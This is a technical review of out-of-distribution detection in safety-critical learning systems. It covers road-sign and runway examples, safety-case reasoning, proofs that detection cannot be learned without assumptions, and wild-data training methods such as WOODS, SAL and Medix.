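# Assuring Out-of-Distribution Detection in Safety-Critical Learning Systems

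## What out-of-distribution detection is and what a safety argument asks of it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising when a learned system faces inputs or conditions unlike those in its training. A neural network that classifies images learns from examples, and its developers measure its accuracy on further examples from the same source. Statisticians describe such a source as a distribution, which gives the probability of each possible input. The measured accuracy applies only to inputs from the training distribution, which are called in-distribution (ID). The network still returns an answer for other inputs, often with high confidence. An OOD detector raises an alarm in such cases so that a person, a second sensor, or a routine that stops the machine can take over.

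Out-of-distribution detection matters most in safety-critical systems, where failure can kill people or destroy property. In these systems, the detector is one part of an argument that the whole machine is acceptably safe, and a good benchmark result is not enough to determine how much the detector adds to that argument.

### Three road signs

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), a review from the University of York, uses the example of a traffic sign detector in a car for the European market. The car's developers write down the conditions in which it should work, such as region, road type and weather, and these make up the operational design domain (ODD). A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images lies inside it, but the model may never have learned the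 sign, so it can be out-of-distribution (OOD) for the model. A common sign blurred by rain on the camera lens is also inside the ODD but OOD for the model if the ODD includes rain and the training photographs were all taken in dry weather, even though the sign's meaning is familiar.

The blurred sign is a case of covariate shift, which *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines as a change in the distribution of the inputs, P(X), while the relation between input and correct label, P(Y|X), stays the same. Semantic shift is a change in the labels themselves, most simply the appearance of a new category. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the examples of a driving system encountering its first bicycle (semantic) and one operating at night (covariate). The distinction affects how to respond, since wiping the lens can fix a blurred image but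 can't teach the model a new sign.

An input can be outside the ODD, OOD for the model, or unsafe, and none of these conditions implies another. The rare sign is inside the ODD but OOD for the model. An input can also be outside the ODD but in-distribution. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) checked a public set of runway images against the landing conditions they had specified, and found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 training images met them. They removed the rest before training. For a network trained on the full set, those images would have been in-distribution, although no one had committed to making the network safe in those conditions.

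An unfamiliar input is not necessarily dangerous. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found that brightening test photographs by a factor of two reduced an image classifier's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that rejected every brightened photograph would have discarded the four in five that the classifier still got right. A foreign road sign can also be unfamiliar but harmless, if it only points to a car park. The safety argument does not cover whether inputs outside the operational design domain (ODD) are safe or dangerous.

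The opposite error is worse. A model can misread an ordinary sign, and even a perfect OOD detector would not flag it. Guérin and colleagues simulated such a detector from the known ID and OOD labels and measured what share of the network's mistakes it caught. The median was below 93% in 18 tests with new classes, and the detector did worse with covariate shifts and deliberate attacks. Even these results overstate what it would catch where new classes are rare, because the share depends on how common they are. Suppose that one image in a hundred shows a new class and that the network misreads 6.3% of the others, as it did with the ordinary photographs above. The network then makes about 7.2 errors per hundred images, and the perfect detector catches one of them.

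### A score and a threshold

Nearly every OOD detector combines a score with a threshold. The score s(x) is computed for each input x, and here a higher score means a stranger input. The detector raises an alarm when s(x) exceeds the threshold t. A simple score uses the classifier's confidence, and it rises as the probability of the most likely class falls. Other scores measure the input's distance from the training examples, or the error a network makes in reconstructing the input.

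Hodge and colleagues sort detectors by their relation to the model. A filter is part of the model and works from its features, which saves computing time but ties the detector's performance to the model's. A wrapper is a separate algorithm around the model, which makes it more independent but adds another component to build and assure. The distinction isn't sharp in practice, since the review counts some detectors that read a network's hidden layers as wrappers. Noise that confuses a model can also confuse a detector that reads its features, as happened in the runway experiment. One monitor there used only four properties of the image (brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges), and another used the runway model's internal features. Under the heaviest random noise, the model erred on 81.6% of images. The image monitor caught all of those errors, but the feature monitor caught about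 one in seventeen.

A developer needs only ID data to set the threshold t. For example, the developer can score 10,000 ordinary sign images not used in training and put t just below the hundredth-highest score. About 1% of future ID images will then score above t. This share of ID inputs that the detector flags is the false alarm rate. The detection rate is the share of OOD inputs that it flags, which can't be estimated from the 10,000 ordinary images because it depends on how OOD inputs score. Foreign signs might all score above t, or none might. A later section discusses a proof that no learning method can make up for this missing information without further assumptions.

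The runway results show how wide the gap can be. With unchanged thresholds, the image monitor flagged all the pictures with medium random noise but only 19.4% of those with medium "frosted" blur. It had flagged 19.1% of the uncorrupted test pictures, so it barely responded to the blur, even though the blur nearly doubled the share of images on which the model erred, from 20.2% to 38.6%. The 19.1% also shows that a false alarm rate holds only for data like those used to set the thresholds. Dario and colleagues had set them at the extremes of the training images, but the test images came from other runways and included some unfamiliar conditions.

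Small false alarm rates also add up. At 10 frames a second, a camera delivers 36,000 frames an hour. If nearly all of them are ordinary, a 1% false alarm rate means about 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds on average. Successive frames resemble each other, so the alarms would probably come in bursts. A designer could require several flagged frames in a row before the car reacts, which would reduce false alarms but also delay the reaction to real problems.

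Research papers mostly report two summary numbers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. It summarises all thresholds at once, including many that nobody would use in a car. FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, does refer to one threshold, but authors disagree about which class is "positive":

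- *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018) treats OOD inputs as positive. The threshold catches 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm.
- *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) treats ID inputs as positive. The threshold accepts 95% of them, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that slip through.

Suppose two sign detectors each have a reported FPR95 of 10%. Under the first convention, the car gets 3,600 false alarms an hour and misses 5% of OOD inputs, while under the second it gets 1,800 false alarms an hour and misses 10%. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) found studies that cite one another but switch between the two conventions without saying so. Even a survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), counts missed OOD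 inputs but describes the result as a propensity for false alarms.

### Learning from partly labelled data

Developers have only a partial collection of the strange things a car could meet. If they had a complete, labelled one, they would hardly need an OOD detector. Detectors that learn from the partial collection are semi-supervised, and they fall into three groups according to the data they use.

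The most common approach uses only clean ID data. The detector learns a boundary around normal inputs and treats anything outside it as suspect. Developers can estimate its false alarm rate from ID data, but they can't know its detection rate until they test it on specific OOD inputs. The training data must be clean because the detector will learn any foreign signs in it as normal.

A second approach adds unlabelled data gathered in deployment to the labelled ID data. These "wild" data are an unknown mixture of ID and OOD inputs. A fleet of cars would collect them at no extra cost, and they include the OOD inputs that the fleet encounters. Because those inputs aren't labelled, the method has to identify them from how the mixture differs from the ID data. What it learns may not apply to next year's OOD inputs if they differ from this year's.

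In the remaining arrangement, the developer has a few labelled anomalies and a large unlabelled set. The labels give direct evidence about some kinds of OOD input, but Hodge and colleagues point out that the detector may overfit to those few examples. A good result on ten known foreign signs is only weak evidence that the detector will recognise an eleventh from another country.

### When the system acts

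A sign detector only classifies, whereas a reinforcement learning agent is a program that learns to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes a state, takes an action and arrives in a new state. These three together are called a transition. The agent also receives a reward, a number that scores the step. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to pick an action in each state, to maximize total reward over time.

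*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos et al., 2025) describes a simulated delivery vehicle that sets its two wheel speeds from 48 range readings. In general tests the vehicle met its requirements. It reached the goal in 60.8% of runs, against a minimum of 60%, and spent an average of 15.5 steps in unsafe zones, against a limit of 20. The verification team then started it 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Success dropped to 57.6%, and the average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps. Such starts were possible but uncommon in training, which placed objects at random. Making them more frequent was enough for the vehicle to miss both requirements, without any single reading that a detector could flag as unusual.

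Shift can also occur in how the environment responds to an agent's actions. Nightfall changes what the agent's sensors report, whereas worn tyres change the friction, so that the same action in the same state leads to a different next state. Every reading may then look normal, and a detector has to examine the whole transition (state, action and next state) to detect the shift.

Reward can be used to train either the detector or the controller it guards. In the first case, the detector is an agent whose action is to flag an input or let it pass, and it earns reward for flagging correctly. Such a detector may have nothing to do with robots. In the second case, reward trains a controller, such as the delivery vehicle's, and the detector checks the controller's states or transitions. This detector may be a plain statistical test that does not use reward. Evidence about one use of reward does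 not transfer to the other.

### From an alarm to less harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Evidence alone does not make a safety case, and *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), on automated vehicles, calls for a separate argument showing how each documented piece of work helps remove unreasonable risk. For learned components, the usual template is *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), which Imrie and colleagues adapted to reinforcement learning.

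In a safety argument for an OOD detector, the context is the operational design domain (ODD), the kinds of shift that the designers expect and the time available to react. The evidence is the false alarm rate, the detection rate for each kind of shift and the delay before an alarm. The argument must then show that a detector with this performance reduces harm. If rain blurs a car's camera, for example, the detector's score must cross the threshold, and the alarm must come early enough for the car to brake. A fallback, the behaviour that takes over after an alarm, must also be available and be safer than carrying on.

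*Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) names two fallbacks: a redundant branch with different sensors or training data, and an emergency mode that ends the trip as soon as possible. A safety argument needs separate evidence for each. The redundant branch helps only if the unusual input is within its own training distribution, and an emergency stop on a motorway is itself hazardous. The argument must therefore also count the harm from false alarms. Suppose the sign detector catches one dangerous situation every ten hours and raises 360 false alarms an hour, each of which triggers the fallback. The alarms reduce harm overall only if a justified fallback prevents more than 3,600 times the harm that a needless one causes.

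*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) turns this reasoning into three measures for a run-time monitor, a component that checks a system while it operates. Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, residual hazard is what remains, and availability cost is the useful work lost. Safety gain can be negative, which AUROC cannot show. The runway study used a simplified version of these measures that counted images. Three monitors in series (one for the ODD, one for OOD inputs and one for signs of model error) cut the share of images with an uncaught error from 20.2% to 10.5%. They also rejected images that the model had read correctly, amounting to 31.1% of the whole test set. Dario and colleagues concluded that this left too little availability for safety-critical use.

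Another difficulty is that aviation sets safety targets per flight or per flight hour, while detection rates are reported per image. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) connects the two for a system that warns pilots of no-entry signs on the ground. It starts with a target of one failed alert per thousand flight hours. After allowing for the rest of the system and the number of signs on a flight, it concludes that the system may miss a sign on at most 2 in 10,000 flights. The system decides from a run of twelve images, so it can miss the sign in one image and still detect it. This protection is weaker under distribution shift, because a problem such as a smeared lens affects all twelve images.

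The York review applies OOD detection throughout a system's life cycle. At specification, engineers should write a measurable requirement, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". During development, the same techniques can find gaps and wrong labels in the training data and identify regions where a candidate model is unreliable. In operation, they can detect sudden anomalies and gradual drift, and an alarm may lead developers to revise the model, the operational design domain and the safety case.

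Hodge and colleagues found that some authors treat an OOD model's recall or accuracy as a measure of how safely it will operate, as if ID meant safe and OOD meant unsafe. They object that even 99% correct performance leaves failures that can cause serious harm. For example, if the sign detector catches 99% of strange signs, the safety argument must still cover how often strange signs appear, what the car does after each alarm, and what happens when the detector misses one.

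## The proof that detection cannot be learned without assumptions

A developer who sets a threshold from ordinary images can control a detector's false alarm rate but not its detection rate. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that no learning method can control both unless the developer knows something in advance about the OOD inputs. Their paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

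### The learning problem

The learner receives n labelled examples, all ID, with labels from 1 to K. It must return a rule h that gives each future input one of these labels or an extra label, K + 1, which means OOD. An unknown share of the future inputs is OOD.

A rule can go wrong on ID inputs, through a false alarm or a wrong class, and on OOD inputs, through a miss. Write R_in(h) for its average loss on ID inputs and R_out(h) for its average loss on OOD inputs. If there is only one ID class and every error costs 1, these are simply the false alarm rate and the miss rate. Fang and colleagues combine them with a weight α between 0 and 1:

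R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

When α equals the true share of OOD inputs, R_α is the expected loss per input in deployment.

Learnability is defined for a family of pairs, each with an ID distribution and an OOD distribution that might accompany it, and for a set H of rules that the learner can choose from, such as all those a given neural network can compute. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm's risk, averaged over training samples, is within ε(n) of the lowest risk in H, where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. The same ε(n) must hold for every pair in the family and every α. Because this standard compares the learner only with the best rule in H, a learner can meet it and still make errors.

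Ordinary supervised learning can meet the equivalent standard for all distributions at once, provided H is not too rich, because its training examples come from the same distribution as its test inputs. In OOD detection, only the in-distribution test inputs come from the training distribution.

### Two sensor faults

Consider a temperature sensor in a cold store whose ordinary readings spread evenly between 0 and 10 degrees. Under fault A, its readings spread evenly between 8 and 12. Suppose half of all future readings are faulty. Any reading above 10 is then certainly a fault, and a reading between 8 and 10 is 2.5 times as likely to be faulty as ordinary, so the best rule flags everything above 8. This rule catches every fault but raises a false alarm on 20% of ordinary readings, so its risk is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10.

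Fault B makes the sensor read low, with readings spread evenly between −2 and 2. The best rule now flags every reading below 2. The table gives the risk of four rules under each fault.

| Readings that the rule flags | Risk under fault A | Risk under fault B |
|---|---|---|
| Above 8 or below 0 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Below 2 or above 10 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Below 2 or above 8 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Below 0 or above 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

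No rule has a risk below 0.20 under both faults. Whatever rule the learner chooses, its risk under one of the faults will be at least 0.10 higher than that of the best rule for that fault. The training readings are ordinary in either case and carry no information about which fault will occur, so collecting more of them would not help.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to AUROC, a measure that needs no threshold. In the sensor example, the best ranking of readings for either fault alone has an AUROC of 0.95, but no single ranking gets above 0.90 on both.

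### Why learning fails

Even with only one possible fault, detection can't be learned if the learner doesn't know how common the fault is. Suppose fault A is the only one, and it affects one reading in a hundred instead of half of them. Flagging the readings between 8 and 10 now adds 0.198 to the risk through false alarms, while accepting them adds only 0.005 through misses. The best rule is now to accept these readings, even though the training data are the same as before.

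Fang and colleagues generalize this by treating risk as a function of α. For any fixed rule, the risk R_α is a straight line from R_in at α = 0 to R_out at α = 1. The learner cannot adapt its rule to α, so its expected risk is also a straight line. The lowest possible risk is zero at α = 0, where the best rule accepts everything, and approaches zero again as α approaches 1, where the best rule flags everything. A line close to zero at both ends is also close to zero in between. With overlap, however, the lowest possible risk rises between those ends (under fault A it peaks at about 0.14), so no such line can stay close to it. Learning therefore requires the lowest possible risk to be a straight line, which the paper calls the linear condition. The family of all conceivable pairs includes overlapping pairs that violate this condition, so in that family detection is not learnable for any H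 whose rules differ at all in what they flag as OOD.

Detection can be impossible to learn even when faulty and ordinary readings never overlap. For example, a faulty sensor might stick at one exact value that ordinary readings never take. A rule that flagged only this value would make no errors, but a finite sample of ordinary readings leaves infinitely many values unseen and doesn't identify which of them is the fault. A detector that accepts all unseen values misses the fault, while one that flags them all raises false alarms on most new readings.

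Fang and colleagues proved that learning can fail without overlap even when H has a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many inputs its rules can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally makes supervised learning possible. They conjectured that it would also suffice for OOD detection if H always contained an error-free rule. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) disproved this in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, using a family much like the stuck sensor, in which each correct rule accepts every number from 0 to 1 except one. They also showed that a richer set of rules doesn't solve the problem. For any learner, there is a non-overlapping pair on which its expected risk is at least α(1 − α), which is 0.25 when half the inputs are OOD, compared with 0.5 for flagging every input.

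### Assumptions that make detection learnable

The simplest assumption that works is a gap between ordinary and faulty readings. If the engineer knows that every faulty reading lies more than 0.5 degrees from every possible ordinary reading, the detector can accept any reading within 0.5 degrees of a training reading and flag the rest. It never misses a fault, and its false alarms become rarer as training readings fill the ordinary range. If the range from 0 to 10 degrees is split into 20 cells, each half a degree wide, a false alarm can occur only in a cell without a training reading. With 1,000 training readings, the expected false alarm rate is below 1%, however unevenly the ordinary readings are spread.

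Garov and Chaudhuri use this construction for inputs with any number of dimensions, and Fang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for detectors that measure the distance to the nearest training examples. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. An input of ten such readings needs at least 20¹⁰ cells, or about ten trillion, and an image contains thousands of numbers. The guarantee still holds in principle, but the worst-case bound is useless for any dataset a developer could collect.

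Garov and Chaudhuri also distinguish two strengths of learnability, uniform and non-uniform. Under uniform learnability, which is close to Fang and colleagues' definition, a sample size fixed in advance is enough for every pair in the family. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm can still reach any target accuracy, but the number of examples it needs depends on the unknown distribution and has no limit known beforehand. A safety case usually rests on a dataset of a given size, so it needs uniform learnability.

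| What the developer assumes | Learnable non-uniformly? | Learnable uniformly? |
|---|---|---|
| ID and OOD inputs don't overlap | No | No |
| A known minimum gap separates them | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and a known limit on how sharply the ID or OOD density changes | Yes | If the ID region has a known maximum width |
| No overlap, and a convex ID region | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
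| No overlap, a convex ID region and an ID distribution with a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If each input is a single reading, convexity makes the task easy, because the detector can accept everything between the lowest and highest training readings. In two dimensions, however, nearly all ID inputs might lie on the edge of a circle. The smallest convex region containing any finite number of them is a polygon that leaves out almost the entire edge, so a detector that accepted only the polygon would flag most new ID inputs.

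Fang and colleagues found an exact condition for learnability when developers work with a fixed number of ID datasets and the inputs are bounded. Detection is learnable if and only if, for each ID distribution, a single rule in H is nearly the best possible on the ID inputs and on every OOD distribution in the family. They call this condition compatibility, and it depends on the rules as well as the faults. For example, one fault might give readings between 11 and 12 and another between −2 and −1, with neither overlapping with the ordinary range. A detector with a single cut-off still can't catch both, but one with a lower and an upper limit can.

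Two other positive results are easy to read too much into. If ID and OOD inputs don't overlap, detection is learnable with a large enough neural network exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition. But a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels can take 256³⁰⁷² values, and a learner with no other assumption has no grounds for accepting an image it has never seen. The second result assumes that some rule makes no errors and that an equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs has a density between fixed limits. This excludes the stuck sensor, whose faults all fall on one value, and an engineer would have to justify that exclusion.

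### Detectors built on generative models

A generative model estimates the density p(x) of the training distribution, and a detector can flag inputs to which the model assigns low density. This approach still requires some knowledge of OOD inputs. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that for every score, there is some OOD distribution against which it does no better than chance, even when p is known exactly. Increasing a score's power against some OOD distributions reduces its power against others.

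The proof relies on a score reducing each input to one number. In the example, the training data consist of two independent measurements, each following a standard bell curve, so the density p depends only on the distance from the origin. An OOD source moves every point onto a diagonal line without changing that distance. A plot of its outputs would look nothing like a plot of the training data, but their density scores have exactly the same distribution, so the AUROC is 0.5.

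In a less contrived failure, real models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, assign higher density to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 photographs. Some researchers concluded that house numbers actually lie in a dense but tiny part of the photograph distribution. Zhang and colleagues think estimation error is more likely, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from that distribution, however long they sampled. They admit that this assumption is untestable.

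They also calculate how small the error could be. In their example, a million ID inputs are equally likely, and a model wrongly assigns 1% of the probability to 10,000 OOD inputs. Each OOD input is then more probable under the model than any ID input. Yet the average log-likelihood of ID data, the usual measure of fit, drops only from −13.8155 to −13.8255, so a developer who checked the model on ID data alone would hardly notice the error.

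Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, object that the ID density p(x) is the wrong quantity even when it is known perfectly. The probability that an input is OOD depends on the ratio of its OOD density to its ID density, and p(x) is only the denominator. In their example, ID readings follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD readings follow one centred on 2. Scoring by the true ID density gives an AUROC of about 0.86, while treating higher readings as more likely to be OOD gives 0.92. If the OOD readings were centred on −2 instead, the second method's AUROC would be 0.08.

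### How well the assumptions fit real inputs

The obvious objection to the theorems is that real OOD inputs are not arbitrary. Rain and foreign road signs, for example, are not chosen to fill the gaps between training images. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a gap between ID and OOD inputs, and because their samples are closer to the average case than to the worst. Fang and colleagues likewise regard detection as learnable when OOD images differ clearly from ID images in both subject and style, but leave open whether it is feasible when the two are similar.

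The reply is fair, but it replaces a mathematical question with an empirical one, and the empirical results are mixed. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. A detector that measured distance in the network's internal features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Training had not required the network to learn features that separate dogs from cats, even though the two differ plainly.

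Scores based on the classifier's uncertainty have a related flaw, because they measure doubt about which ID label applies. A photograph that contains two ID objects is ambiguous without being OOD, and an OOD image can look clearly like one class. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images also accepted more than 60% of OOD images on average.

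Larger models reduce the problem slowly. To estimate the best any detector could do with a model's features, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both ID and OOD features. Even with the largest model they tested, the classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on OOD images chosen to resemble ImageNet's. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, since a non-linear classifier might do better. Existing detectors did worse than the linear classifier. They could have recovered much of the difference by using only the most informative features, but the best features for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others.

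Training with sample OOD images helps only as far as the samples are representative. In one test, a network learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the OOD samples. It then recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to the ID classes.

The best score also depends on the model. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores. On a convolutional network, scores based on the classifier's raw outputs did best for OOD images close to the training classes, while scores based on the geometry of its features did relatively better on more distant images than on close ones. On fine-tuned vision transformers, the best scores mostly measured how poorly a few main directions in feature space reconstruct the input.

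Measurements on a new network's training data partly predicted which detection scores would work well for it, without any OOD images. When the predictions were transferred from one convolutional network to another, the shortfall against the best score was 55–80% smaller than with the strongest single fixed score. On ImageNet models and vision transformers, though, a random shortlist of scores did about as well as a predicted shortlist of the same size. A developer who retrains or replaces the model therefore can't assume that the old detector is still a good choice.

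Unlabelled data from deployment, the "wild data" of the next section, can supply some of the missing information, but using them also requires assumptions. A proof in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) compares two situations that look identical without labels. In one, 10% of new inputs are OOD, and their scores are distributed like the top 1% of ordinary scores. In the other, nothing is OOD, but the ordinary scores have drifted upwards. A method that must keep false alarms to 1% under such drift can flag only 1% of the inputs in either situation. It would catch about 9% of the OOD inputs in the first situation, whereas the original threshold would have caught them all.

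### What a guarantee has to state

Hodge and colleagues point out that safety claims about an autonomous system are conditional on its operational design domain. A claim about the detection rate must also specify the class of OOD inputs it covers, because otherwise "the detector flags 95% of OOD inputs" has no definite meaning. Without such a class, conformal prediction, which sets thresholds from ID data, can bound the false alarm rate but not the miss rate.

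For the cold store, the claim could be that the detector flags all readings more than 0.5 degrees from every possible ordinary reading. The engineer would then have to show from the sensor's electronics and failure records that real faults produce such readings, because ordinary readings cannot show this, however many there are. For a road sign detector, the claim might cover rain blur up to a stated severity and signs from named countries, with a separate detection rate for each. The guarantee would then give no detection rate for a sign covered in graffiti, so the safety case would have to treat a miss as possible.

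## Learning from unlabelled data collected in deployment

ID data carry no information about which OOD inputs a system will meet. Recordings from a deployed system contain some of these inputs, but they are not labelled as OOD. Three methods published between 2022 and 2025 train a detector on such recordings, called wild data, together with labelled ID data. Each method has a mathematical guarantee, but the detection performance it guarantees falls as OOD inputs become rarer in the recordings.

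### What the mixture reveals

All three methods describe wild data with a model that the statistician Peter Huber published in 1964:

P_wild = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out

Under the model, each wild input is OOD with probability π, which the developer doesn't know. Otherwise it is ID and follows the same distribution as the labelled training inputs.

In the cold store example, fault A gives readings between 8 and 12 degrees and fault B gives readings between −2 and 2. Suppose the engineer has 10,000 unlabelled readings from the deployed sensor, and 10% of them are faulty. Under fault A, about 500 readings lie above 10 degrees and none lie below 0. Under fault B, the counts are reversed. The engineer can therefore choose the right rule without labels.

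The same reasoning applies to images, because the share of wild inputs that a detector accepts depends on its miss rate:

share accepted = π × miss rate + (1 − π) × (1 − false alarm rate)

If 10% of the wild frames are OOD (π = 10%), a detector with a 5% false alarm rate accepts 85.5% of the wild frames when it misses no OOD frames, and 87.5% when it misses a fifth of them. Among detectors with equal false alarm rates, the one that accepts the fewest wild frames therefore misses the fewest OOD frames. Over 10,000 wild frames, the two detectors' acceptance counts differ by 200, well above the chance variation of a few dozen. If π were 0.1%, the counts would differ by only two frames, too few to distinguish from chance variation.

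This comparison ranks detectors, but it doesn't measure their detection rates. Suppose a detector flags 5% of ID frames and 14.5% of wild frames. It may be catching every OOD frame if π = 10%, or 52.5% of them if π = 20%. If a safety case requires a detection rate, a person still has to label some of the wild frames.

### WOODS: fewer accepted inputs under a false alarm limit

*Training OOD Detectors in their Natural Habitats* (Katz-Samuels, Nakhleh et al., 2022) turned the ranking idea into a training method called WOODS. It trains a network to accept as few wild inputs as possible while keeping the false alarm rate on labelled ID inputs below α and the classifier's own error below τ. In the experiments, α was 5% and τ was twice the classifier's loss before this extra training.

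WOODS scores an input x by its energy, −log Σ exp(f_k(x)), where f_k(x) is the classifier's raw output for class k. Energy is low when the output for at least one class is large. Training pushes the energy of labelled ID inputs below zero and the energy of wild inputs above it. Among the wild inputs, this mainly affects the OOD frames, which have no similar labelled frames. Raising the energy of the ordinary frames would also raise the energy of similar labelled frames and break the false alarm limit.

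To enforce the limits, WOODS adds a penalty for each violation and increases the penalty's weight after every training epoch in which the violation persists. This technique, the augmented Lagrangian method, is standard for constrained optimisation but was rarely used with neural networks. Katz-Samuels and colleagues enforced the false alarm limit with a tolerance of 0.05, as large as the limit itself, so a developer would have to measure the finished detector's false alarm rate on separate data.

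Their guarantee covers a classifier with two classes and uses smooth substitutes for the miss and false alarm rates. With n labelled and m wild inputs, the detector's average loss on OOD inputs exceeds the best achievable by at most a constant times

(ε_n + ε_m) / π

with high probability. For a suitably limited family of detectors, ε_n and ε_m shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size. The division by π is expensive. When π falls from 10% to 0.1%, the term grows a hundredfold, and the developer needs about 10,000 times as much data of both kinds to bring it back down.

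The guarantee also requires that some detector in the family reaches the lowest OOD loss while using its whole false alarm allowance. The requirement that the family be limited is harder to meet, since a large network can fit even random labels. Katz-Samuels and colleagues argue that their training restrains the network in several ways, for example by penalising large weights, but they don't calculate a bound for the network they trained.

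### SAL: a filter followed by a classifier

*How Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduces SAL (Separate And Learn), a method that uses gradients to try to pick out the OOD inputs before training on them. For one image and one label, the gradient measures how fast the network's loss changes as each weight changes. Images that don't fit what the network has learned tend to give larger gradients than images that do.

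SAL has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled ID images and average its gradients over them. This average is the reference gradient.
2. Compute a gradient for every wild image, using the classifier's own prediction as the label, and subtract the reference.
3. Find the direction along which these differences are largest overall, measured by the sum of their squared projections. Mathematicians call it the top singular vector. The score of an image is its own squared projection.
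4. Set a threshold T that, for example, 95% of the labelled ID images stay below. Wild images that score above T become candidate outliers.
5. Train a second classifier to separate the labelled ID images from the candidates. This classifier is the detector that goes into service.

The method works when OOD images have large gradients that point in roughly the same direction, because the top direction then aligns with those gradients. It also depends heavily on the predicted labels in step 2. In a test with 100 ID classes, the detector missed 1.9% of OOD images, but it missed 57.4% when Du and colleagues replaced the predicted labels with random ones. Step 5 also helps, since the filter's score missed 33.6% when used directly as a detector.

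Du and colleagues prove bounds on two of the filter's error rates, each of which holds with a probability of at least 90%. The share of ordinary wild images that the filter wrongly selects is small if the classifier can reach a very low loss on ID data and both datasets are large. The share of OOD images that it misses is small if the datasets are large relative to 1/π and the wild data differ enough from the ID data.

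They measure this difference as ζ, the distance between the average gradient on ID data and the average gradient on wild data. If the lowest achievable ID loss is close to zero, the main part of the second error disappears when

ζ ≥ 1.011 √π

With π = 50% and photographs of textures as the OOD images, they measured ζ = 2.49, well above the required 0.71. They conclude that real data meet the condition easily.

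That conclusion doesn't extend to rare OOD inputs. Only a fraction π of the wild data differs from the ID data, so ζ is proportional to π, while the requirement shrinks only with √π. At π = 0.1%, the measured ζ scales down to about 0.005, but the requirement is 0.032. The bound then allows the filter to miss at least 97% of the OOD images. The filter could do better in practice, but the theorem would no longer guarantee it.

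A further theorem shows that the finished detector's risk approaches the best achievable, provided the developer has enough data. As π falls, the required number of labelled images grows at least as fast as 1/π², and the required number of wild images at least as fast as 1/π⁴. Reducing π from 10% to 0.1% therefore multiplies the wild data requirement by at least 100 million. Both requirements also grow with the number of weights in the network. The network in the experiments has about two million weights and learned from 25,000 labelled images, so the theorem gives no useful number for it.

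The proofs rest on some further conditions:

- The network's weights stay within a bounded region, and its loss is smooth.
- The label that the classifier predicts never has a higher loss than any other label, which holds for the usual loss functions.
- The wild images are independent draws from the mixture.
- Future OOD inputs come from the same distribution P_out as those in the wild data.

An engineer can check the first two from the design. The other two are claims about the world, and a safety case would have to support them with evidence.

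### Medix: medians in place of a top direction

A few extreme values can shift an average much more than a median. If the 5 in 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 becomes 500, the average jumps from 3 to 102 while the median stays at 3. Abbas, Falahati and colleagues (2025), in *Medix*, use the median's robustness to build a different filter. They take the median of the wild gradients separately for each weight and measure its distance from the ID reference gradient. In a preliminary test, this distance grew steadily as they added pictures of house numbers to 10,000 photographs of animals and vehicles.

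The Medix filter reverses that process. For each wild image, it calculates how much removing that image would shrink the distance, then it removes the k images with the largest effect. It repeats this until the changes become small. The removed images serve as candidate outliers, and a final classifier learns from them as in SAL.

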